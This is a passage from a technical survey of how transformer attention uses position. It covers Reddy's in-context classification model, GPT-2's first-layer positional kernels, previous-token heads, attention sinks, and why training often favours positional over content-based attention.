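Even without a projection, the separation holds only up to the first layer. A head's value and output matrices act on the whole vector, so they can write content into the position coordinates and vice versa. In *Give it Space!*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) tried to prevent this in a six-layer text encoder with 48 position coordinates and 720 content coordinates. Each part had its own normalisation, queries, keys and values, and only the feed-forward layers combined the two. The encoder scored about as well as ordinary ones on standard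 benchmarks, but its position coordinates still took on content. In deeper layers, they clustered by sentence, so they represented the document's structure as well as each token's index.

Conversely, a model that starts with position and content mixed can supply its later layers with a cleaner position signal. Adler and colleagues found attention heads that write a second position code into directions the original embedding does not use. Position accounted for 90–99% of the variance in these heads' output.

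### Reddy's in-context classification model

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, used a concatenated code to study how a small transformer learns from examples in its input. Each vector has 63 content coordinates and 65 one-hot position coordinates. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. Its query dimension is 128, equal to the full width, so the query-key matrix can have full rank.

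A sequence contains eight items, each followed by its label, and ends with a target item that the network must label. Each item belongs to a class, each class has one of 32 labels, and at least one of the eight items shares the target's class. The network can solve the task by memorising which label goes with which class. It can also find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label, which works even for new classes. Reddy measured this second ability with classes that never appeared in training.

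More classes, more variation within a class, and more repetition of a class within a sequence favoured copying over memorisation. When a few classes were common and many were rare, as with words in natural language, the network learned to do both.

The model copied using an induction head. In the first layer, each label stores the content of the item before it, and in the second, the target attends to the label whose stored content matches its own. The first step must use position because, although labels are recognisably different from items, a new item's content doesn't indicate which label follows it. The second step must use content because the matching pair can be anywhere in the sequence.

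Reddy then replaced both attention layers with formulas. The first layer's weights became

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_1 \delta_{i-1,j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\beta_1 \delta_{i-1,k}}},$$

where $\delta_{i-1,j}$ is 1 if $j$ is the previous position and 0 otherwise. This is the four-position table above, extended to any length and with a single learned number $\beta_1$ in place of the 4s. A second number, $\alpha$, sets how strongly the second layer matches content. With just these two attention parameters and the classifier, the model reproduced the effects of the training data and the sudden onset of copying.

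Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research made a similar replacement in two-layer attention-only transformers, in a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the previous-token head, so a fixed table described that head almost completely. For the induction head, which depends on content, a simple matching rule recovered only about 65%, so the head did more than the rule captured.

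### Why the sequences start at random positions

Reddy's sequences have 17 tokens, but the position code has room for 65. Each sequence is placed at random within that range, starting at any of 49 positions. Reddy chose this to favour a translation-invariant rule, one that works the same way wherever the sequence starts.

If every sequence began at position 0, the labels would always be at the odd positions from 1 to 15, and the target would always be at 16. A head could then pick out the labels by giving high scores to the odd positions in one row of its lookup table. With random windows, the same position holds an item in some sequences and a label in others, so a preference for particular positions no longer picks out the labels. A rule based on distance still does, because the token just before the target is always a label.

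The random windows also determine how much of the table gets trained. With a fixed start, only eight positions would hold a label, and the network would need only eight previous-token entries. With random starts, 63 positions can hold a label. A position in the middle of the range holds one in 8 of the 49 windows, but position 1 does in only one, so the rows near the ends get less training if all starts are equally likely. Reddy's measures average over 1,000 test sequences, so they would hardly change if those rows were weaker.

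The one-hot code remains absolute even with random starts. The table still has a separate entry for every pair of positions, and the network has no coordinate for a 66th position.

### Why copying appears suddenly

Accuracy on new classes first rises slowly and then jumps to nearly 100%. Before the jump, the first layer attends evenly to all available tokens, and the network learns to guess one of the labels in the sequence, which can raise its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. At the jump, previous-token attention and attention to the correct label appear together. All six training runs showed this pattern.

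Reddy explains the jump by the way the two layers depend on each other. In a simplified calculation with $N = 8$ pairs, the target's attention weight on the correct label is

$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y} + 2N}, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1} + N}.$$

The fraction in $y$ is the first layer's attention to the previous token, where $N$ is a typical number of competitors. If $\alpha$ is 5 and $\beta_1$ is 0, the correct label gets a weight of 0.10. Raising $\beta_1$ to 4 increases this to 0.83. If $\alpha$ is 0, the weight stays at 0.06 whatever $\beta_1$ is. Improving either layer helps little until the other has improved, so the gradients start small and then grow quickly.

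The classifier is a third link in this chain. While the network is learning to guess among the labels present, the classifier learns to recognise them, so any later improvement in attention helps more. Reddy tested this by using only eight labels and putting all of them in every sequence, which makes guessing among them useless. Only two of six runs then learned to copy.

The target also attends more and more to the labels as a group during the slow phase. In a three-parameter version of the model, Reddy represented this as a positional preference for tokens at odd distances. The jump still happened when he removed that preference, so this pattern was not a necessary step towards copying.

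### Position as a variable in a readable program

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) keeps position separate from content in every layer. Its Transformer Programs are small transformers that convert into Python code after training. Token and position are separate one-hot variables, and each head reads one variable for its queries and one for its keys. Each module writes its output to its own new coordinates, so nothing overwrites the position variable, but the vectors grow with every head.

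When a head's query and key both read only position, its attention pattern depends only on position. On a copying task much like Reddy's, with letters as items and digits as labels, the first head learned a previous-token table, which the program prints as a list of rules: position 2 attends to position 1, position 3 to position 2, and so on, counting from 0. The one exception is position 9, the last, which attends to position 0 instead of position 8. The program still got every test example right, presumably because position 9 can only be the end of a sequence, where the second head doesn't need the first head's output, so training didn't require that entry to follow the pattern.

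Other heads combine position and content. In a program that sorts digits, one head selects a 1 when the current position is 1 or 2, and a 4 when it is between 3 and 6. This head uses only the $M_{pc}$ block, so its attention depends on both the current position and the tokens present.

Friedman and colleagues reported accuracies above 99% on five of seven algorithmic tasks, though ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, especially with longer inputs. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, showed that such figures can overstate how well a program works, because they count each output token separately. On ranking symbols by frequency, 82.89% of tokens were correct but only 16.45% of complete answers were. Readable attention made it easy to trace the error in one wrong answer, where a head had counted the 4s correctly but the classifier's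 weights used that count to favour the wrong symbol.

### Position in the scores but not in the values

In the image model of Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, queries and keys come only from position vectors, and values come only from content. This amounts to keeping $M_{pp}$ and dropping the other three blocks, so every image gets the same attention weights. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, a small model of this kind reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the same model with ordinary attention. Fixed positional weights were enough for most of the performance on this task, where nearby image patches usually belong together.

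They also proved that, on a simplified dataset, training leads such a model to group the patches that belong together, even though other solutions classify just as well. The result depends on the data. When they trained an ordinary one-layer image transformer on random patches, with labels computed from groups of neighbours, it reached a low test error but its position vectors did not reflect the groups.

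*Shortformer* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2020) adds sinusoidal position vectors to the inputs of the queries and keys at every layer of a language model, but not to those of the values. The aim was to let a model that reads a long text in segments save time by reusing the vectors from the previous segment. Those vectors would contain outdated positions if position were part of them.

Elhage and colleagues used a similar scheme in their 2021 models, one that is almost the opposite of Reddy's. Content and position still share one query-key matrix, so all four terms of the score remain mixed, but no head can copy a position vector between positions. This rules out another kind of induction head, which Elhage and colleagues mention for models with position embeddings in the residual stream. In that kind, one head finds the earlier copy of the current token and copies its position vector to the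 current position, and a later head attends to the position just after that earlier copy.

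## Positional attention in the first layer of GPT-2

The input to GPT-2's first layer is exactly the sum of one token vector and one position vector, both learned from web text, so the expansion into six score terms applies directly to a real language model. Most of the results below concern GPT-2 small, which has twelve heads per layer, numbered 0 to 11.

### The shape of the position vectors

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For the 1,024 position vectors, which have 768 entries each, the first three directions account for about 90% of the variance. The vectors form a helix along these three directions, circling repeatedly and drifting slowly to one side as the position increases. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) confirms the helix and credits its discovery to Scherlis in 2022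 and Yedidia in 2023. It also reports an orderly pattern in every pair of the first six directions, so the curve has more structure than a three-dimensional plot can show. The vectors for the first and last positions lie well away from the helix.

A helix makes relative position easy to use because, as with sinusoidal vectors, moving one place along the sequence is nearly the same rotation everywhere. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023), in *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position*, found that learned position vectors contain wave-like components, and that heads shift the phase of these waves to attend to neighbouring tokens. The helix is also less surprising if the similarity between two position vectors depends mainly on the distance between them. It then follows mathematically that the main PCA directions are approximately sine waves, and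 two waves of the same frequency trace a circle.

The position vectors are also nearly at right angles to the token vectors. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports a maximum cosine similarity of 0.15 between any token vector and any position vector (0 is a right angle). Most of the position information is in about 40 of the 768 coordinates, and token vectors vary least along the main position directions. Training has therefore made adding the two vectors close to concatenating them, although the architecture doesn't require this.

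After about the first 100 positions, the position vectors also have nearly constant length, which Gibson found in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. Together with the near-right angles, this reduces the mixing of position and content by LayerNorm. The length of the sum is then approximately

$$|e_j + p_j| \approx \sqrt{|e_j|^2 + |p_j|^2} \approx \sqrt{|e_j|^2 + C^2},$$

with $C$ a constant. The divisor still changes from token to token, but a given token has nearly the same divisor wherever it stands.

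Other models with learned absolute embeddings have less regular vectors. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, measured how similar position vectors are at different distances in several model families:

| Model | Similarity of position vectors as distance grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | falls, then oscillates strongly |
| OPT, 350 million parameters | oscillates much as in GPT-2 |
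| OPT, 125 million and 1.3 billion or more | no regular oscillation |
| Galactica (trained on academic papers), smaller versions | oscillates |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | closer to a steady fall |
| CodeParrot (trained on Python code), 110 million | oscillates, but not as in GPT-2 |
| GPT-2 small's design, trained on neuroscience articles | falls weakly for about 450 tokens, dips below zero, then returns to zero |

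Training therefore does not always produce a strong helix. Architecture, size and training text all seem to affect the helix, and Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillation is useful or an artefact. More commonly, nearby positions have more similar vectors than distant ones, which is enough for a head to attend more to nearby tokens.

### A rising term and a wave

Kamoda and colleagues studied the first layer to explain how GPT-2 reassembles words that its tokenizer has split, such as "sapiens", which becomes "sap" and "iens". A head that does this needs to attend to tokens that are both nearby and related to the current one. The researchers computed the six score terms from the weights, without running the model on any text.

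Two of the terms combine to favour nearby tokens. The first pairs the query bias with the attended position. It increases almost linearly from the start of the sequence to the end, so under the causal mask it favours recent tokens.

The second is the position-position term, which is wave-like because the position vectors are. For a query at position 500, for instance, it rises and falls along the sequence and is also high near the current token. Kamoda and colleagues compare the rising term to ALiBi's distance penalty and the wave to sinusoidal and rotary encodings. GPT-2 learned rough versions of both without having either built in.

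A rough calculation shows why head 3 benefits from both the rising term and the wave. The rising term covers a range of about 200, which becomes 25 after division by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, or 0.025 per position over 1,000 positions. On its own, it would halve the attention weight only every 28 positions, far too gradually to pick out the last few tokens. Over 200 positions, however, the difference grows to 5, and a token that far back gets about 1/148 as much weight as the current one. The rising term can therefore suppress the wave's distant peaks, while the wave sharpens attention near the current token. Kamoda and colleagues found almost no trace of the distant peaks after softmax.

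This preference is much stronger in some heads than in others. Attention spread evenly from position 500 would give each token a weight of 0.002. The two position terms alone give the most favoured position a weight of roughly 0.2 or more in heads 3, 4 and 7, but only about 0.01 to 0.02 in most of the others.

### Head 7 and head 1

To check the calculation against real text, Kamoda and colleagues ran GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and averaged the attention weights from position 500. Head 7 put most of its attention on the nearest tokens, much as the position terms predicted, but head 1 attended mainly to the current token, which they did not predict.

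The difference comes from the spread of the scores. In head 1, the content-content term ranges from about −47 to 127 for randomly chosen tokens and is highest when the attended token matches the current one. The position-position term ranges only from about −40 to 0. After division by 8, the content scores can differ by about 22 and the position scores by about 5, so a matching token easily outweighs position. In head 7, the content-content term spans only 66 before division, while each of the two position terms spans roughly 200 or more.

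| | Head 7 | Head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the content-content term | −35 to 31 | −47 to 127 |
| Tokens with the highest content scores | frequent partners of the current token | copies of the current token |
| Agreement with common word pairs (0.5 is chance) | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Average attention from position 500 | nearest tokens, as position predicts | mainly the current token |

Head 7 also responds to content. When the current token is "iens", the two tokens with the highest content-content scores, out of a vocabulary of 50,257, are "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The agreement score in the table measures how well the content-content term separates token pairs that often occur together in text from pairs that do not, and head 7 has the highest score in the layer. Position restricts its attention to the last few tokens, and content changes the weights among them.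 Averaging over many texts hides the effect of content because a different nearby token gets more weight in each text.

The researchers also measured the contribution of each term by removing it. They subtracted one term from the scores, applied softmax again, and compared the new weights with the original ones using the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j},$$

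where $Q$ holds the original weights and $P$ the weights without the term. A value of 0 means that removing the term changes nothing. In the earlier example with positional scores of 0, 0 and 4 and identical tokens, removing position leaves equal weights and gives a divergence of 1.60. With positional scores of 0, 0 and 1, the divergence is only 0.12.

Four terms made relatively large contributions in GPT-2's first layer: the two position terms, the content-content term, and the term that pairs the query bias with the attended token. The two cross terms, which pair a token with a position, contributed less. This agrees with Ke and colleagues' observation that the cross terms looked uniform in BERT.

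The term that depends only on the attended token raises the scores of certain tokens whatever the current token is, so a head can respond to content without comparing two tokens. The term's correlation with token frequency is −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1, meaning that rarer tokens tend to get higher scores.

Removing terms one at a time can understate the total effect of position. The rising term and the wave both favour nearby tokens, so when one is removed, the other still shifts some attention towards them. Removing both at once would show how much attention depends on position overall.

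### Computing positional kernels despite LayerNorm

Gibson calculated the positional kernel of every head in the first layer, meaning the attention pattern it would have if all tokens were identical. To get around LayerNorm's divisor, Gibson adds and subtracts the current position's vector $p_i$ in each key, which splits the key into two parts with different approximate divisors:

$$k_j \approx \frac{(e_j + p_i)W_K}{\sigma(e_j + p_i)} + \frac{(p_j - p_i)W_K}{\tilde\sigma_j}, \qquad \tilde\sigma_j = \sqrt{\frac{|p_j|^2 + C^2}{d}}.$$

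Here $d$ is 768 and $C$ is a typical token vector length, halfway between the shortest and the longest. The first part is computed as if the attended token were at the current position, so this part depends on $j$ only through the token. The second part contains only positions. If both divisors were exact, the two copies of $p_i$ would cancel and leave the original key.

The approximation is most accurate for nearby tokens, because $p_j$ is then almost the same as $p_i$ and the first divisor is almost exact. The second divisor is cruder, but it applies only to the small difference $p_j - p_i$. Most first-layer heads give the majority of their attention to roughly the last 50 tokens, so errors further back have little effect.

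The kernel then follows from the second part alone:

$$K_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot (p_j - p_i)W_K/\tilde\sigma_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Gibson compared the reconstructed attention patterns with the true ones on 100 texts from OpenWebText. The total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the attention weights, was typically 0.05. This figure is for heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which all have broad kernels, so it does not show how well the method works for sharply focused heads.

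From position 500, with "the" as the current token, the twelve heads have three types of kernel:

- Slowly decaying kernels spread attention broadly over the preceding text, mostly over about 50 tokens. The six heads in the accuracy test have this type.
- Local kernels concentrate on the last few tokens. Heads 3, 4 and 7, which had the strongest preference for nearby positions in the work of Kamoda and colleagues, attend mainly to the previous five.
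- Uniform kernels favour no part of the text in particular.

The kernels mostly keep their shape as the current position moves along the sequence. GPT-2's first layer therefore uses the position embeddings mainly to represent distance, although the model could have learned a separate preference for each absolute position.

A broad kernel also makes a head's output easier to predict. If the tokens were independent draws from the same distribution, the variance of the sum in the denominator of the attention weights would be

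$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j K_{ij}e^{c_{ij}}\Big) = \mathrm{Var}(e^{c})\sum_j K_{ij}^2.$$

When attention is spread evenly over 50 tokens, $\sum_j K_{ij}^2$ is 1/50, so the standard deviation of the sum is about one seventh that of a single content factor. The denominator is then almost constant within a given kind of text, and the head computes approximately a fixed weighted average of the recent tokens.

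Gibson used this to predict what six heads together contribute to neurons in the first feed-forward network. The predictions needed only the weights and one sample text to estimate the denominators. Across 1,000 other texts, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contributions. One neuron responds to British spellings and names such as "colour" and "London", while American ones such as "color" and "Texas" have the opposite effect. The approximation is less accurate when a text has an unusual share of common words like "the", as the Bible and computer code do.

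The six heads show that a head can attend by position and still output information about content. Their weights depend mainly on distance, but the value vectors still contain information about the tokens, so the weighted average gives later layers information about the text's topic.

### A previous-token head run on position alone

Because every position has its own vector, a previous-token head could work as a simple lookup in which the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $i-1$. Farrell analysed a small model with a first-layer head that comes close to this.

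Farrell's *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. Its learned position vectors also form a helix, and their lengths stabilize after the early positions. As in GPT-2, the first and last positions are exceptions.

In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell ran the model on random tokens with position vectors only, with token vectors only, and with both. The query was at position 8, counting from 0. With position vectors only, the previous-token head put almost all its attention on position 7. With token vectors only, it put all its attention on the start-of-text token. With both, it attended mainly to the start-of-text token and position 7, and positions 6 and 8 received about 0.07 each.

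Position alone is therefore enough for this head to locate the previous token, but in normal use token content also affects the pattern. The sharper pattern in the position-only run may also be partly artificial. If the model normalises its input as GPT-2 does, leaving out the token vectors reduces the divisor and enlarges the position scores.

Another head in the same layer attends mainly to the token two places back. With position vectors only, it gives 0.59 of its attention to that token, 0.28 to the token one place back and 0.10 to the token three places back. Adding the token vectors spreads the attention further, so the head computes roughly a weighted average of the last five tokens.

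The lookup works at nearly every position but fails at the start of the sequence. With position vectors only, the previous-token head cannot attend from position 1 to position 0. Farrell then tested whether the model, having seen token A followed by token B, would predict B when A appeared again. When the pair followed the start token, B had an average probability of 0.055. When A occupied position 0, the probability fell to about 0.000007. The failed lookup may not be the cause of this drop, because the model had probably always seen a start token in training.

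### Previous-token heads with blurred positions

GPT-2's main previous-token heads are in later layers, and they do not seem to rely on looking up the previous token's exact position. One test replaces each group of ten neighbouring position vectors with their average, so all ten positions share one vector. A head that identified the previous token by its position vector could then no longer tell it from the others in its group.

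GPT-2 small's output hardly changes. On a prompt that requires copying a phrase, the model still gives the correct next word a probability of over 99%. The main previous-token heads, in the third, fourth and fifth layers, also keep almost the same attention patterns. Performance starts to break down only when the groups contain about 50 to 100 positions.

In the first layer, averaging makes little difference to most heads but affects heads 4 and 7. This fits the kernel results, because averaging over ten positions distorts a kernel that covers five tokens much more than one that covers 50. The test is therefore evidence against the lookup account for later previous-token heads, but not against positional attention in the first layer.

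The later heads must get the order of nearby tokens from another source. The causal mask provides it by making what a first-layer head collects depend on how much text comes before. A second experiment supports this. It prevents every fifth position from attending to the position before it in the first four layers but leaves the position vectors intact. The clearest previous-token head, head 11 in the fifth layer, then loses its regular pattern at those positions.

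Early heads apparently use the original position vectors and the mask to write a revised position code into the residual stream. Running the model on one token repeated 1,024 times isolates this code, because any differences across the sequence must then come from position. The code is almost the same whichever token is repeated. By the third layer, it forms another helix, which lies in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the original but follows a different path.

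Previous-token heads in the third and fourth layers use this code indirectly. Near the current position, their scores rise steadily towards later tokens, and the mask removes the future ones. The current token would then score highest, but the heads also give a low score to any token that matches the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

Suppose the score rises by 1 with each position. Without any penalty, the current token gets 0.63 of the attention and the previous one 0.23. If the head lowers the current token's score by 3, its share drops to 0.08 and the previous token's rises to 0.58. The mechanism also predicts that the pattern will fail when the same token appears twice in a row, because the penalty then applies to the previous token as well, and the pattern does fail in that case.

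Head 11 in the fifth layer is much more precise. On average it gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens together, whereas head 3 in the fourth layer gives it only about twice as much. Head 11 seems to combine the signals of the earlier, less precise heads. Averaging the revised position code in groups of ten just before the third layer destroys the pattern of a previous-token head in that layer, but doing the same just before head 11 has little effect on head 11's pattern.

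This head also affects the model's predictions. On a prompt where GPT-2 should copy "turtle" after "ninja", redirecting the head's attention and doubling its output changed the top prediction to "pirate", with a probability of 65%. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changed, probably because the earlier heads still supplied the correct information. This account is less secure than the analysis of the first layer, which uses the weights, because much of the evidence for it comes from attention patterns on individual prompts.

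### Attention to the first position

Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first position, whatever token is there, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. A head can use the sink to do almost nothing, because attending to a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. Kamoda and colleagues cite a finding that in GPT-2 medium the value vector at the start token is 19.4 times shorter than average.

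The attention sink in the first layer has been traced to the high variance of the first position vector, which raises that position's score through the LayerNorm divisor. The effect depends on the head and the length of the text. In head 7, for instance, a rising term in the attention score lifts nearby tokens above the first position once the text is long enough, and the sink disappears.

The last position has the opposite irregularity, with unusually low variance and position-position scores close to zero. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that its embedding is undertrained because GPT-2 never had to predict a token after the 1,024th.

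The sink is stronger in the deeper layers and has a different cause there. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces it through three steps. The first feed-forward network turns the first position vector into a vector with extremely large values in three coordinates. The residual stream carries these values to later layers. The query biases and key weights in those layers respond most strongly to the same three coordinates, which raises the score of the first position for every query.

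The researchers tested this on 300 passages of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured how much attention the second half of each passage gave to the first position, averaged over the fourth to eleventh layers:

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
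| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Remove all query biases | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

If attention were spread evenly, the first position would receive about 0.034 of it. It normally receives over 16 times that, and the amount depends almost entirely on the position vector rather than the token. Removing the biases or the key weights leaves part of this attention sink in place, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that other components also contribute.

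In Farrell's two-layer model, by contrast, the start token's own vector attracts the attention, and the position vectors weaken the effect. A bright first column in a heat map can therefore come from position in one model and from content in another.

Attention sinks also appear in models without absolute embeddings. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the share of heads that give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses rotary embeddings, the share was 94% with the start token and 89% without it, and from the third layer onwards it was 95% either way. They attribute this to the causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is not a mixture of several tokens, and the feed-forward networks detect and amplify this difference. In Mistral 7B, removing the start token reduced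 the share from 87% to 2%, so the sink in that model depended on the token.

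## Why training often settles on positional attention

A head's query-key matrix can hold a positional table, a rule for comparing tokens, or a mixture of the two. When more than one of these would lower the loss, which one the head learns depends largely on the training data, the starting weights and the number of layers.

### A signal that repeats in every sequence

Each position has the same position vector in every sequence, but its token varies. Suppose a model trains on 16-token sequences drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. Every sequence contains positions 5 and 16, so training can adjust the attention score between them on every sequence. A particular pair of tokens occupies those two positions in only about one sequence in a million. If attending from position 16 to position 5 helps at all, the model should learn to do it long before it learns a rule about tokens. This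 is an inference, and it overstates the gap because what the model learns about one token can carry over to tokens with similar vectors.

Repetition alone does not give a position vector influence; the vector must also help to predict the answer. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) analyses a task in which the model must name a token, given the sum of the token's vector and the vector of a randomly chosen position. After one idealised gradient step from zero weights, the position has almost no effect on the model's output. The step depends on the difference between the average input for each answer and the average over all inputs. Both averages contain the same position component, so it cancels.

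*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which both position and content predict the answer. A trigger token appears twice in each sequence, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In training, $\ell$ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger and another $\ell$ come after the token to be copied. The second trigger is therefore at position $T = 2\ell+3$, and the token to be copied is always in the middle, at position $\ell+2$. A model can find it by attending to the token after the earlier trigger, as an induction head does, or by attending to the middle. Attending to the middle is a positional shortcut, meaning a rule based on fixed positions that works on the training data but is not the rule the task defines.

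Their one-layer model uses concatenated one-hot codes, and each position also receives the identity of the previous token. In their simplified account, which leaves out the cross terms, a single gradient step with one trigger and one value of $\ell$ gives the query-key matrix two main terms of equal strength. The positional term raises the scores of positions $\ell+2$ and $\ell+3$ when the query is at position $T$. The content term raises the score of any position right after the trigger, wherever the trigger appears.

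If $\ell$ varies, every sequence still strengthens the same content term, but each value of $\ell$ strengthens only its own positional term. The outcome depends on the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with that value of $\ell$. Longer sequences count for less because attention starts out spread over more tokens. If $\ell$ is always 10, the ratio is 1. If $\ell$ is spread evenly over the values from 10 to 19, it falls to 0.14.

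Kawata and colleagues proved that a low ratio leads to the content rule and a high ratio to the positional shortcut. The shortcut fails when the two gaps differ. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of different triggers, so more triggers favour position, because the training sequences are divided among more content terms. The proof covers one large gradient step on each weight matrix, but they saw a similar switch in experiments with ordinary training. The repetition argument therefore holds in this task only when a few arrangements make up much of the training data.

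### A solvable model with two minima

Changing the amount of data can cause a similar switch even when the data's variety stays the same. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, using an attention layer simple enough to analyse mathematically.

Each input sentence has two tokens, and each token is a vector of $d$ random numbers. The position vector is all 1s for the first token and all −1s for the second. The layer uses the same trainable vector $w$ for queries and keys, and its values are simply the input vectors:

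$$f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(x+p)\,w w^\top (x+p)^\top}{d}\right)(x+p).$$

The layer thus reduces each token to one number, its dot product with $w$ divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The score between two tokens is the product of their numbers.

The layer has to imitate a target that mixes two kinds of attention:

$$y(x) = \left[(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x\,w_* w_*^\top x^\top}{d}\right) + \omega A\right]x.$$

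The first part of the target depends on content, through a random vector $w_*$ that the layer must learn. The second part is a fixed table $A$, in which each token puts 0.6 of its attention on itself and 0.4 on the other token. The target is purely content-driven, or semantic in the paper's terms, when $\omega = 0$ and purely positional when $\omega = 1$.

The layer can reproduce the table $A$ by pointing $w$ partly along the first position vector, which shifts the first token's number up and the second's down. If we ignore the tokens' own contributions, a shift of 0.45 gives each token a score of 0.20 with itself and −0.20 with the other. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

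Positional attention can also imitate part of the content-driven target. A number multiplied by itself is never negative, so content-driven attention also favours, on average, each token attending to itself. For the token vectors that Cui and colleagues used, the average weight a token gives itself is about 0.56. A fixed table with this weight is a reasonable first approximation even when $\omega = 0$.

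Cui and colleagues found two important minima of the training loss, which are values of $w$ where no small change lowers the loss. At the positional minimum, $w$ overlaps with the position vector but not with $w_*$, and at the semantic minimum the reverse is true.

Which minimum has the lower training loss depends on $\alpha = n/d$, the number of training sentences divided by the dimension of the token vectors. With $d = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 2$ means 2,000 sentences. Over a sizeable range of $\omega$, the positional minimum has the lower loss when $\alpha$ is below a threshold $\alpha_c$, and the semantic minimum does when $\alpha$ is above it. The threshold generally rises with $\omega$, because a larger $\omega$ weakens the content signal, which then takes more data to detect.

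The researchers call this switch a phase transition, by analogy with physics, because it is abrupt in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow together. Part of the derivation lacks a rigorous proof, but simulations with $d = 1{,}000$ agree well with it. A likely reason for the switch is that the semantic solution requires estimating all $d$ entries of $w_*$, while the positional solution needs only the right amount of a direction that is present in every input.

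At $\omega = 0.3$, 70% of the target attention depends on content, but the positional minimum still has the lower training loss when data is scarce. Once the amount of data, measured by $\alpha$, passes the threshold $\alpha_c$, the semantic minimum has the lower training loss and the test error drops noticeably.

Cui and colleagues also compared the attention layer with a two-by-two table of trainable weights that depend only on position. Below $\alpha_c$, the attention layer has a higher test error than the table. The table has only four weights to learn, and in the limit they converge to the target's average attention weights, which are the best values for any fixed table. At the positional minimum, the attention layer's scores still vary with the tokens, which probably adds noise. The layer has a lower test error than the table only above a second threshold, which was at or above $\alpha_c$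 in every setting they tried.

The transition also appeared with a more realistic model or more realistic data. Correlated tokens and separate query and key weights both increased the amount of data needed for the semantic minimum to have lower loss than the positional one. Adding a trainable value matrix made little difference.

### Which minimum training reaches

The theory shows which of the two minima has the lower loss, but gradient descent does not always reach that one. In their main experiments, Cui and colleagues started $w$ either at the position vector or at $w_*$. Starting at $w_*$ requires knowing the answer in advance, so these runs confirm that the minima exist but do not show that ordinary training would find them.

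Other runs used random starts and Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, at $\alpha = 2$. With $d = 100$, they could end at either minimum. In higher dimensions they reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither. This suggests that the positional minimum is easier for training to find, in addition to its advantage in loss, but the evidence comes from one setting of a very simple model.

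A counting task shows that two such solutions can also exist in a more ordinary transformer. The input is a sequence of 15 letters from a 15-letter alphabet, and at each position the model must output how often the letter there occurs in the sequence. For the shorter input A, D, D, C, the correct output is 1, 2, 2, 1. The model has one attention layer, a feed-forward network, and learned token and position embeddings that it adds together.

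Cui and colleagues produced each solution by holding either the positional or the content-related part of the weights at zero during training. They then removed this constraint and continued training. The weights changed only slightly, so each solution was at or close to a minimum of the full model's loss.

In the positional solution, the attention pattern is nearly the same for every input. Each position gives extra weight to itself and spreads the rest evenly. The result contains the current letter and a rough tally of all the letters, and the feed-forward network computes the right count from it. In the semantic solution, identical letters attend more to each other, so attention does more of the counting. Both solutions reach close to 100% test accuracy. Training can settle on positional attention here because the feed-forward network can do the rest of the counting.

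### The initial size of the position vectors

Learned position vectors start as random numbers, and their initial size can change what the model learns. Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024) tested this on Sudoku-like puzzles in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*. Each puzzle is a four-by-four grid in which every symbol may appear only once in each row and column, and the model must fill in one marked square. The model receives the grid as a list of 16 tokens, so information about rows and columns has to come from its position vectors.

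The researchers trained four-layer transformers with one head per layer on 8,000 puzzles, using 15 random seeds for each setting. For the learned vectors they varied only the scale of the starting values. All the models in this table reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training puzzles:

| Position vectors | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Learned, starting scale 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Learned, starting scale 1 (the default) | 0.89 |
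| Learned, starting scale 2 | 0.38 |
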